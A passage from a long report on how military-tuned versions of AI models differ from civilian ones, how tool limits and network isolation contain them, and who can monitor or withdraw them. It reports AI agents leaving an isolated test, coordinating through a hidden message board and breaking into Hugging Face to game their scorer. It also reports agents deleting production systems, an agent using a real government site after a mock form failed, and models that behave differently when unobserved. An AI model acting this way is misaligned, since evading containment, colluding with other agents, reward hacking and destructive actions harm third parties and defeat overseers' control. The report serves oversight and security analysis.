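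*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) examines how deployment context affects a model's preferences between countries. The contexts it uses are kinds of writing, such as a news article, a Reddit post and a school essay, so it doesn't cover operators either.

The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Suppose someone has broken into the computers that control a fuel depot. The model has three options:

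- gather more information while the depot keeps running
- disconnect the depot, which stops deliveries for a day
- break into the server that the attack came from and disable it

In one version, the system prompt says, "You advise the security team of a commercial fuel company." In the other, it says, "You advise the security team of a navy fuel command." The facts, options and weights are identical, and neither prompt mentions a test. Researchers run each version 200 times. Suppose the model recommends breaking into the server 10 times for the company and 30 times for the navy, or 5% against 15%. The standard error of the difference is:

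√[(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 200] ≈ 0.03

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 16 percentage points. The researchers could be fairly sure that the operator's identity changed the recommendation in this scenario. They couldn't yet say that military prompts make the model more aggressive in general, because all 400 answers were to the same question. They would need dozens of scenarios and several wordings of each prompt to show that.

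The difference would not prove that anything is wrong, either. A navy may have legal authority to strike back at an attacker's computers, while a company usually does not, so a competent adviser might well advise them differently. The researchers could test this by adding a sentence to both prompts saying that lawyers have approved all three options. If the gap closed, the model had probably been responding to the difference in legal authority. If it stayed at ten points, the military role itself would be making the model more likely to recommend an attack, and a company's experience with the model would understate how often it recommends one to the navy.

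Researchers could then give the model working tools on an isolated practice network, under both the navy and company prompts, and tell it to investigate without touching outside systems. Recommending a break-in when asked is advice, but carrying one out after that instruction would exceed the model's authority. If the model did so more often for the navy than for the company, the military prompt would be bringing out a loss-of-control problem that the company might never see.

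## Whether a model tuned for the military is still the same model

A bank and an intelligence unit could use the same model with different system prompts. In practice, the unit's model may have different weights, because developers make special versions of their models for governments. Further training can remove some faults and add others, so the bank's experience would then be a less reliable guide to how the unit's model behaves.

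### What is public about government versions

Claude Gov, a set of custom models for agencies working in classified environments, is the best-documented example. Anthropic announced it in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) and claimed that the models refuse less often when handling classified material, understand intelligence and defence documents better, and are stronger in languages that matter to national security. It also claimed to have tested them as rigorously as its other models, but the announcement includes no test results or description of how they were built.

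According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report described Claude Gov as a lightly fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not released until September 2025. The name "Claude Gov" must therefore cover more than one model, and what is true of one may not be true of the next.

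Some civilian agencies also need Claude adjusted for their work. In 2025 the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix this. It is unclear whether the fix changed the weights. The court also wrote that Anthropic agreed that August to deliver Claude Gov to civilian agencies, Congress and the judiciary. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's earlier statement that only people in classified environments could use Claude Gov. The Department of Veterans Affairs called its own product "Claude for Government", so the court may have used one name for two products.

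Agencies want military-tuned versions because ordinary safety training can interfere with lawful work. In tests for *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark based on military doctrine, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B refused questions about when a unit may open fire, apparently because of terms like "engage" and "hostile intent". DeepSeek R1 refused questions in nine categories. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) introduced three further sets of realistic military queries that current models are likely to refuse.

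The Pentagon has asked OpenAI for something similar. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported on contract text calling for a version with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft clause that it rejected. A government lawyer confirmed that the text came from the final contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI had already said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it would not supply "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. That promise would still allow it to fine-tune a safety-trained model to refuse less.

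Less is known about the models on GenAI.mil. Vincent calls them "government-tuned", but when the Pentagon announced ChatGPT Mil it promised "a familiar commercial experience" and listed chat, files, projects and custom GPTs (saved set-ups for repeated tasks). None of these features requires new weights, so ChatGPT Mil could run on the same model civilians use. The contracts do not show whether the companies supplied new models either. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, in which four companies agreed to build prototypes that later became the basis of tools on classified networks. A prototype could be a new model or an existing one inside new software.

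### How much of the original each change keeps

If the military version differs only in its system prompt, it has all the same dispositions as the civilian one. But the prompt may bring out a tendency that a civilian user such as a bank never sees, as the experiments on framing suggest.

Lighter filters also do not change the weights. A filter is a separate program that checks what goes into or comes out of a model and can block it. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of one kind of request, and the commercial filter catches nine in ten of them. Civilian users would see harmful answers 0.2% of the time and military users without the filter 2% of the time, though the model behaves identically. Versions of Claude may differ in this way. The court found that the safeguards on the commercial version can sometimes intervene, while those on Claude Gov only record risk scores. A comparison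 of complaints from the two groups of users could therefore mistake a missing filter for a difference in the model's own tendencies. "Usage-policy exceptions for government and military customers" covers the contracts behind such differences.

Fine-tuning does change the weights, though the change can be small. In a common method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the developer leaves the original weights fixed and trains a correction to them:

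W(new) = W + B × A

If W is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. B could have 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A could have 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The developer would then train about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many as W holds. It is not public whether any supplier makes its government versions this way.

The insecure-code experiments showed that even a little narrow tuning can have wide effects. But training a model to answer more questions about weapons isn't meant to correct a habit of hiding failed tests, so that habit would probably survive. So if the bank finds a fault, a lightly tuned version probably has it too. That makes the finding more useful to the intelligence unit than a clean result from the bank, because the tuning may have added a fault.

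A developer can also change the aims of training. Anthropic trains its mainline, general-access Claude models on a constitution, and says that some specialised models do not fully fit it. A spokesperson has said that Anthropic would not necessarily train models for the US military on the same constitution, although at the time it offered specialised customers no alternative one. If the constitution shapes character as much as Anthropic hopes, training a model without it could change the model's character as well as which requests it refuses.

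A military model that the developer trained separately from the beginning would have the least in common with the civilian one. The two would share no weights, but they would probably share much of their training data, and the same staff would probably choose similar rewards. In the blackmail simulations, models from five developers behaved in much the same way, so separate weights don't guarantee that two models will have different faults.

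Even an unmodified copy can become outdated. According to the court, Anthropic has to train a new model to replace an old one. The Pentagon and its cloud providers then test the replacement before approving it. If the bank switches to a new release during that testing, the two customers have different weights under the same product name.

### Training on classified data

Models on classified networks have so far processed secret documents but have not been trained on them. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the training would take place in accredited data centres, where the Pentagon would pair a copy of a model with the data. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data,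 and company staff with security clearance would see it only in rare cases. It planned to test the models' performance with unclassified material first, such as commercial satellite images.

Giving a model a surveillance report to read doesn't change its weights, but training it on thousands of reports would. What the model learned could then affect its answers to people who never had access to the reports. Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center, warned that a model might reveal an agent's name to military staff without the right clearance, according to myportal.gr's *Πεντάγωνο*.

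This plan would make the military model less like the civilian one, but how much depends on unpublished details. A few thousand satellite images might teach it to recognise one kind of vehicle. Years of battlefield assessments could also teach it how their writers think, including how readily they call something a threat. If those writers tend to overstate threats, the assistant could learn to do the same, and the bank would have no reason to notice. Outside researchers could not inspect the data to find out why.

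An adversary could still learn a lot from the civilian version. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) point out in *Mind the Gap* that the commercial models underneath military-tuned ones are publicly accessible. Someone could search the public model for inputs that make it fail, and some of those inputs would probably still work on the military version. They suggest that governments may need to insulate military AI from commercial models altogether. That would make such attacks harder to prepare, but the armed forces would also lose the warnings that come from millions of civilian users.

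### What surveillance data did to a small model

In an informal 2026 experiment, researchers tested whether training a model for tasks like those in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon could make it misaligned in general. They used data about privacy and rash independent action as substitutes for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

The group made three sets of training data, each with 3,000 user questions paired with answers that were wrong or encouraged bad practice, such as not turning on two-factor authentication. One set eroded privacy mildly, another eroded it strongly, and the third encouraged acting alone when the risks were unclear. The group generated the examples with a version of Qwen 3 8B modified not to refuse requests, then fine-tuned a separate copy of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on each set.

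They repeatedly asked all the models open-ended questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o scored each answer for alignment, coherence and resemblance to the training data. An answer counted as emergent misalignment only if it was coherent, badly aligned and unlike the training data. For example, an answer about tracking every human being would not count if it came from a model trained on privacy erosion, because it would be too close to the training data.

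| Training data | Misaligned answers | Alignment score (0 to 100) | Harmful-content score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.25% | 74.1 | 4.8 |
| Weak privacy erosion | 0.25% | 79.0 | 3.3 |
| Strong privacy erosion | 11.25% | 55.0 | 14.4 |
| Rash autonomy | 0.00% | 74.3 | 4.2 |

The percentages are consistent with 400 answers per model, which would mean 45 misaligned answers after strong privacy erosion and one from the original model. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The weak privacy data did no measurable harm, and the model trained on it scored slightly better for alignment. The group had expected the strong result but was a little surprised by the other two results, and thought more training data might have changed them.

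The experiment has limits. The model was far smaller than anything the Pentagon buys, and another model generated the data. GPT-4o did all the grading, so any blind spot it has would affect every score. The autonomy data covered rash action in general, not weapons.

A more serious problem is that the training examples don't look much like surveillance work. In them, the assistant tells people not to protect their accounts, which harms its own users, much as the model in the insecure-code experiment did. An intelligence assistant that compiles a file on a suspect is doing what its user asked, possibly with legal authority. Giving the insecure code a legitimate purpose removed most of the misalignment in that experiment, so real surveillance tuning might do less damage than these results suggest. Researchers could test this by training one model on bad privacy advice and another on lawful,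 authorised surveillance tasks, then asking both the same questions.

The results are still a reason to check. The assumption that narrow training has narrow effects held for two of these data sets and failed badly for the third. The two privacy sets differed only in degree.

### Whether faults can travel back

The researchers concluded that training a model for surveillance could make it less trustworthy everywhere it is used. That follows only if the surveillance model and the civilian model have the same weights. If a developer copies the civilian model and tunes the copy, the original doesn't change. The Pentagon's plan to train models on classified data also involves a copy, and Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military* describes the results as separate versions.

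A fault in the military version could reach civilians only if something from that version entered the training of a later civilian model. For Claude Gov, conversations are unlikely to be the route, since the court found that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. Training examples are a more plausible route. A developer that writes thousands of questions about weapons, with helpful answers, may well reuse them to stop its public model from refusing a history student's questions. If some of those answers were written without enough care about who is asking, the public model could learn the same carelessness.

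Developers also use models to write training data for other models, which can pass on traits that no reader would spot in the data. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues told a model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned only on those numbers, sometimes became fond of cats as well. This effect, called subliminal learning, appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. The same method also passed on broad misalignment. In their experiments, both models had to start from the same base model, as a civilian model and its military version would.

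Newer studies reach different conclusions about how general this effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to the fine-tuning method described above. If that is right, a developer that updates all the weights in the usual way may face little risk from it. But the explanation is based on openly available models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, and Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models.

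*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up traits related to the teacher's, as well as the trait itself. A developer that checked a new civilian model only for the military version's known faults could therefore miss a neighbouring one. The paper measures transfer by the gain in log-probability:

gain = log p(after training) − log p(before training)

This can make a rare trait look important. A rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 and a rise from 5% to 50% both give a gain of about 2.3, but only the second would be obvious to users.

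Faults could pass from a military model to a civilian one if a developer trained the civilian model on the military model's output, but this is speculative, as there seems to be no public report of it. Faults can pass more easily the other way, because a government version made by fine-tuning a commercial model starts with all of the commercial model's faults.

### What developers could disclose

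Developers could resolve most of the uncertainty by publishing a few facts that aren't secret. For each government version, a developer could name the commercial model it was based on and state whether the prompt, the filters or the weights were changed. If the weights are supposed to be identical, the developer and the military customer could each compute a cryptographic hash of their copy, a short code that changes if any number in the file does, and compare them. A mismatch would not prove that the model had been retrained, because converting the file to another format also changes the hash.

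Knowing how much extra training a fine-tuned version received would help in judging whether it is still the same model. Anthropic already considers this amount when deciding whether a new version needs a new assessment, so it presumably knows the figure for Claude Gov. It could also describe the training data in general terms and say whether that data, or any of the government version's output, was used to train a later civilian model.

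The amount of training does not show how much a model's behaviour changed, so someone would have to run the same tests on the military and commercial versions. The Pentagon may be close to doing this. According to the court, its evaluators compare each new Claude model with "model baselines" before approving it. If one of those baselines is the commercial version, the department could publish how often the two differ.

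Suppose testers find 20 faults in the commercial model and 20 in the government version, and 17 are common to both. A fault that the bank reports would then have roughly an 85% chance of affecting the intelligence unit, so the unit should act on the warning. But 3 of the unit's 20 faults would never show up at the bank, however many tasks its agent completed. If the two versions shared only 4 faults, the customers would be using different models for most practical purposes, even if the product had the same name. Training on classified data would probably raise the number of faults found only in the government version, and testers without clearance would have trouble guessing what to look for.

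## What permissions, tool limits and network isolation prevent

Testers might never find a fault that exists only in the intelligence unit's version of a model. The unit can still limit the damage by giving the assistant no way to send messages, which prevents it from leaking secrets through them.

Organisations mostly use four barriers. They can withhold a tool, restrict a tool's permissions, cut the network off from the outside, or require a person to approve each action. How much each barrier protects depends on the harm.

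### One harmful act at a time

The table compares the bank's coding agent with the unit's search assistant.

| Harmful act | What could stop the bank's agent | What could stop the unit's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Sending confidential data to an outside website | A network filter that allows only approved software sites | No tool for sending, and no route out |
| Breaking into another organisation's computers | The same filter | No tool for running code, and no route out |
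| Deleting live records | No permission to touch them | No tool for changing records |
| Putting a security hole in software | A reviewer who notices it | No tool for changing software |
| Reporting a failed job as finished | A rule that blocks any change that fails its tests | Separate software that lists the files that failed to load |
| Leaving out reports that point to a different conclusion | Rarely relevant to its work | An analyst who checks the sources |
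| Persuading people to loosen its limits | Nothing technical | Nothing technical |

The unit's assistant is much safer than the bank's agent against leaks, break-ins and damage to records, but no safer against misleading answers. It may even be less safe there, because the bank can test code automatically and the unit has no equivalent test for an intelligence assessment.

The bank depends heavily on its network filter, because an agent that can run code can build most of the tools it lacks. If the bank took away the agent's email tool, the agent could write a short program that sends email, and only the filter would stop the message. A list of approved tools can therefore make an agent look more restricted than it is.

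Software also has to enforce permissions. The agent that wiped a company's production database had been told to change nothing, but it could still delete everything. Similarly, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026), Amazon's agent Kiro set out to upgrade a service and, without needing anyone's approval, deleted the whole thing to start again, causing a 13-hour outage.

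Network isolation is the best of the four at preventing harm outside the organisation. An assistant on SIPRNet or JWICS has no direct way to attack a bank, however badly its training went. People still carry files between networks, though, and an analyst might copy the assistant's answer into an unclassified memo. That route is slow and always involves a person, so it would be hard for a model to escape through it, but a wrong conclusion could easily get out.

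Human approval covers the widest range of actions, since a person can in principle refuse anything. It fails when reviewers have too much to check or can't judge what they are checking. If the bank's agent makes 300 changes overnight and a reviewer spends two minutes on each, the review takes ten hours.

The Pentagon has already had trouble with reviewers who could not judge the work of human engineers. ProPublica's *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* revealed in 2025 that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the department's computer systems. Americans with security clearances, known as digital escorts, oversaw the work but often lacked the expertise to police it. One said, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell". An official who approves an AI agent's commands could easily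 be in the same position.

### Harm that isolation does not stop

An isolated model's mistakes can still cause harm outside its network. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command had used Claude during strikes on Iran to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Claude worked in tightly controlled parts of a classified environment and had no connection to "effectors", so it could not issue a weapon command. But if it had put the wrong building on a list of targets, a person acting on the list could still have attacked that building.

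Isolation doesn't prevent sabotage of work inside the network either. Suppose the unit lets its assistant save summaries in the store of reports, so analysts don't have to ask the same question twice. A misleading summary would then appear in later searches, and the assistant might cite it as a source. The unit could prevent this by restricting the assistant's write permission to a separate folder that its searches skip.

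The Pentagon is about to try a use of AI whose mistakes could weaken network isolation. In October 2026 the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, gave the Air Force 180 days to run a small trial of AI-aided tools for classifying documents, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon memo orders AI classification pilot within 180 days*. The department has a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warned that an AI system could misclassify documents faster. Allies may never see a document they need if the system marks it too high, and staff could move a document to a less protected network without breaking any rule if the system marks it too low.

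Permissions on individual documents can also leave some secrets unprotected. The readiness assessment in Garrett Lee's example is more sensitive than any of the records used to produce it, and a user with access to all those records could obtain the assessment even if nobody had decided they should. MeriTalk reported that Lee advises protecting what a system can infer as well as what it receives.

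People can also loosen a model's restrictions as they come to trust it. Army Cyber Command, which defends the army's networks and attacks enemy networks, is training AI agents for roles such as network analysis. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that none had strayed yet, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. He credited a tight framework that treats each agent like a new human operator and limits what it can do.

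Eubank also wants to reduce the guardrails step by step. For now, he said in MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), all the agents' work has "a human in the loop", and people check it daily. But a good record under supervision won't reveal an agent that misbehaves only when nobody is checking, so the command might not discover the fault until it has removed the guardrails.

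### How much access military models have

The intelligence unit's assistant has far less access than the bank's agent, but some military models have more than either.

The Pentagon is cautious about deploying models on GenAI.mil. Before a model joins the platform, the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, builds its environment. A former defence official told Tucker that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, then looks for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out. OpenAI and Pentagon officials also told Tucker that they did not want to use the platform's models for combat.

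Military staff had already been building agents on the platform for six months when one anonymous official told Vincent in September, "I can't build agents." Google added a tool called Agent Designer on 10 March, as Kelly (2026) announced for the company. It builds agents from users' descriptions of tasks in ordinary language. According to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, the department offered the tool to all its personnel, with no coding experience needed.

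By mid-April, users had built more than 103,000 agents, according to Breaking Defense. The agents had run about 1.1 million sessions, an average of roughly 11 each, so many were probably little used. Some of the most popular agents draft standard documents, such as reports on lessons learned from an operation, and a person is meant to review each draft. Such an agent has more material to read than the unit's assistant but not necessarily more power to act.

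The September official instead wanted a programming interface for connecting other software to the models and a way to use them inside an email inbox. Both would make an agent much more useful and much harder to contain. An agent that reads an inbox also reads whatever strangers send, and if it can reply, it can pass on what it has read.

Agent-building has continued since. In November Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said his team works with military units to build tools on platforms including GenAI.mil and Maven. One of its agents cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a Google-sponsored page, reports more than half a million custom agents. Neither source mentions a programming interface or inbox access for ordinary users, so the official's complaint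 may still be accurate.

The NSA may be giving a model much more dangerous tools. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* relayed a Financial Times report that the agency was using Claude Mythos for offensive cyber operations and that Anthropic had placed about six engineers there. It is unclear whether Mythos was used in live operations, and the NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report. If the report is right, the intelligence unit's barriers would make no sense there, because a model without code tools or a connection to other networks is of little use for breaking into computers.

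A military deployment can therefore be more isolated than a bank's or far less isolated, so we can infer little about which barriers are in place just from knowing that an army runs the model.

### How OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test

The most detailed evidence about failed barriers comes from an attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well several models, running as agents, could exploit software weaknesses. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. But they could install software through a shared internal service that had its own internet connection, and they found ways to use it to leave one another messages and to reach the internet.

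The messages began in May, during training. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity late that month, but the leaders who responded to a security incident on 5 July did not see its significance. The security team blocked one known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which wiped the agents' message board. OpenAI then resumed its tests, and by 8 July agents had set up a new board and were back on the internet.

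Over the next few days, agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed in public, and used them to help break into the company's systems. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI did not know its agents were involved when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Three days later, it found evidence that they were responsible.

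METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's request. They identified about 1,200 agents that had used the message board and about 700 that joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had worked out within four hours how to cheat on any of the test's tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept their cheating. The scorer OpenAI was using did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

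The number of agents probably made the barrier much weaker. Suppose each agent has a 0.1% chance of finding a way past it, and that their attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n agents succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

If each agent independently has a 0.1% chance of getting past a barrier, the chance that at least one of 1,200 agents does so is about 70%. The agents' attempts were not independent, because they shared what they found, but sharing also meant that one success could help hundreds of others. A barrier that would almost certainly hold against the bank's single agent might fail in a developer's large test.

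### Gaps that people left open

Human error contributed to most of the year's other known incidents, including the break-ins during Anthropic's misconfigured tests. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

In a milder case, Anthropic told a model to fill in a mock copy of a government form. The copy didn't work, so the model went to the real State Department website. Between May and August, these tests produced 20 incomplete visa applications, according to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code nella rete del Pentagono per due mesi, Accenture nega*. The department processed none of them and reported no damage to its systems. Anthropic said its agents may look for another route when blocked, especially if their instructions are ambiguous. The real form was on a public website, so the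 model could reach it without breaking in. A filter that allowed only the mock site would have prevented this.

The most serious allegation about a military network involves a contractor at the consultancy Accenture, which rejects it. WIRED reported on 29 October that the contractor had linked a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to a Pentagon production system that several intelligence agencies use. The agent reportedly worked for about two months with administrative access to the system, which runs on the unclassified NIPRNet. According to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026), the agent appears to have sent the contractor's passwords and a map of the network to an outside website.

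Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations without merit. It did not name the investigators or make clear whether it denies that the connection happened, and the Pentagon declined to comment on its systems. The outside website had a known weakness that could let attackers steal credentials, but there is no public evidence that anyone used it. WIRED relied on unnamed sources. TechRadar's *'It’s 100 percent a national security threat'* reports that one of them called the incident a threat to national security, while the Accenture employees who learned of it allegedly did not treat it as urgent.

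If the allegation is true, the contractor removed most of the protection by giving the agent their own login. This gave the agent an administrator's permissions and let it skip the security checks in the normal login process, according to The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* (2026). The agent also needed internet access to do its job, which NIPRNet could provide. None of this requires a misaligned model. The published accounts do not make clear whether the agent sent the data on its own initiative or because of how the contractor had set it up.

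The case still matters to people who think the risk lies in the weights. A civilian product on a personal account would have been working inside a military system that the Pentagon had never approved it for. Any fault in the commercial version of Claude would have come with it, however the Pentagon had tested its own models.

There is no evidence that the agent reached a classified network. But military staff often test software on NIPRNet before moving it to SIPRNet or JWICS. Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, warned that code could work normally on NIPRNet and do something malicious after the move. A coding agent could therefore damage a classified network without running there, if nobody reviewed its code properly. Senator Mark Warner's claim in June about Mythos and classified systems is more directly about those networks, but experts doubt it, so it is weak evidence that isolation fails.

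Barriers around a model can fail. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, but unauthorised users got in through a third-party contractor, according to the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). Better behaviour by the model would not have kept them out.

### Whether the gap or the model was at fault

Supporters of the deployment view can point out that people had left a gap in every one of these cases. OpenAI's choices also made the July attack more likely. It had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents most involved had used a very large amount of reasoning effort and often worked on tasks that may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

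But a gap does not explain why a model uses it. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and at least one reasoned that the attack was arguably unauthorised but might still lead to a solution. OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to training. One training run that contributed to the main model had reinforced attempts to find hidden files and probe the limits of the test environment, and these attempts had become more common. If that tendency is in the weights, every copy of the model has it. Closing one gap didn't remove the tendency, since the agents found another gap within days of the July repair.

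One comparison within the incident helps to separate these explanations, although it was not a controlled experiment. An unreleased research model drove most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of similar scale that OpenAI has since released, played a smaller part, although it also copied some private test data to a public page. Both models faced similar barriers, so the difference may come from their training, but OpenAI may also have run more copies of the research model or let it reason for longer.

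The agents also behaved differently from one another, although many presumably had the same weights. About 500 of those on the message board did not join the attack. One refused to take part after concluding that another agent's activity was malicious, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Only some agents, then, acted on whatever tendency the training had produced. Messages from other agents may explain the difference. In one case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and another set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead.

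OpenAI concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Its technical report, OpenAI (2026), lists changes to pre-training and reinforcement learning as well as tighter network controls and better monitoring. The company also quarantined the research model's weights, which suggests it thought some of the danger was in them.

Other developers' models have caused trouble too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents built by leading companies did things their users did not want, got out of test environments or invented results. One company's badly built test cannot explain them all. But without knowing how many tasks the agents completed without trouble, nobody can use this count to predict how often the bank's agent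 will misbehave.

The intelligence unit's assistant could not have done what OpenAI's agents did, even with the same weights, because it cannot run code. But OpenAI had not meant its agents to have a route out either, and they found one through a service with connections both inside and outside. The unit should therefore look for anything that links its assistant to a better-connected network, such as the system that brings in software updates, and check whether the assistant could send data out through it. The unit should repeat this check whenever the assistant gets a new tool.

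## Who can monitor, correct or withdraw a model on a classified network

The intelligence unit would have to check its assistant itself, because isolating the assistant from the internet also shuts out the company that built the model. If that company learned that the model hides failures, it could not search the unit's logs for examples or install a corrected version, though it could probably do both at the bank.

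The best public evidence about this trade comes from *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, Anthropic's lawsuit over the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist it. In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled largely for the company and described what a supplier can do to a model after delivering it.

### A cloud service and a classified network compared

The civilian column below describes a model that its developer hosts. The classified column is based mainly on the court's account of Claude Gov. The safety stack is the set of filters, classifiers and monitoring around a model.

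| | Civilian cloud service | Classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads the logs | The customer, and the developer's automatic safeguards | The Pentagon and its contractors |
| Who runs the safety stack | The developer, whose safeguards can sometimes intervene | The customer, whose copy records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene |
| How fast a fix arrives | Possibly hours for a new filter, much longer for new weights | Only after the developer trains a new model and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it |
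| Who can switch the model off | The developer or the customer | The Pentagon |
| Who hears of an incident | The customer, and the developer if its safeguards notice or the customer complains | The Pentagon, which can choose whether to tell the developer |

Anthropic cannot see the risk scores. The scores might show which prompts deserve a closer look, but the court did not say whether anyone in the Pentagon reads them.

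Civilian oversight is weaker than the civilian column suggests. Anthropic does not monitor outside customers' use for sabotage. Its safeguards mostly look for harmful requests, so they would probably miss an agent that hides a failed test, and Anthropic would hear about it only if the bank complained. Having the logs doesn't guarantee that anyone notices a problem either. In July, OpenAI took days to realise that its own agents, running on its own systems, had broken into Hugging Face. A bank that gets the model through another company's cloud may share much less with the developer.

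Anthropic could fix the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because it found out about them. It told the court that, apart from the contract dispute, its government customers had only praised Claude's performance. Claude Gov may have had no serious faults, or military users may not have reported them, and Anthropic had no way to check.

These findings are about one supplier, and others may have more access to their models or less.

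### How the court judged the fear of sabotage

The government's case against Anthropic rested on a four-page memo that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, wrote in March 2026. He feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought the Pentagon had broken one of its limits on use. He also warned of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and of hidden biases or backdoors.

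Anthropic answered with declarations from its chief science officer and its head of public sector, who said that its role ends when it hands the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. After that, the model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. Any fix has to come as a new model, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the Pentagon's tests, which include prompts that mimic real uses. Anthropic's limits on use exist only in contracts, because it has no technical means of enforcing them.

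The government offered no evidence against any of this, and its position changed. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his second declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern" and that the threat was "model poisoning", meaning Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version.

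The court called the fear of interference during an operation "entirely unfounded". It accepted that a supplier could try to hide an unwanted function in an update, but noted that many of the Pentagon's other technology suppliers could do the same. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It had audited Claude for malicious or unintended software and did not claim to have found any.

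The finding about access is fairly well supported. It rests on Anthropic's description rather than an independent inspection, but the government had good reason to dispute it and did not. The finding about poisoning is narrower. The court accepted that the Pentagon's tests were adequate because the government gave no evidence that they weren't. The experiments on conditional misalignment give some reason to doubt the tests, since several models passed standard tests and then misbehaved when a particular cue appeared. A supplier could in principle deliver a poisoned model that passes, but the government had no evidence that Anthropic intended to.

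An accidental fault would reach the Pentagon the same way as a deliberate one, in new weights that had passed the Pentagon's tests. Clearing Anthropic of sabotage therefore does not show that its models are free of faults. The company was cleared because it cannot interfere with a model after delivery, which also means it cannot repair one.

Michael's memo also mentions an Anthropic executive who had asked a software supplier about the use of Claude in a military operation, which Michael treated as a sign of hostility. The record does not show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job or had a moral or legal concern. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection. If the worry was about Claude's ability, it was an ordinary safety question from people who could not see the logs. A supplier that saw the Pentagon's reaction might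 hesitate to ask a similar question.

### How long it takes to remove a model

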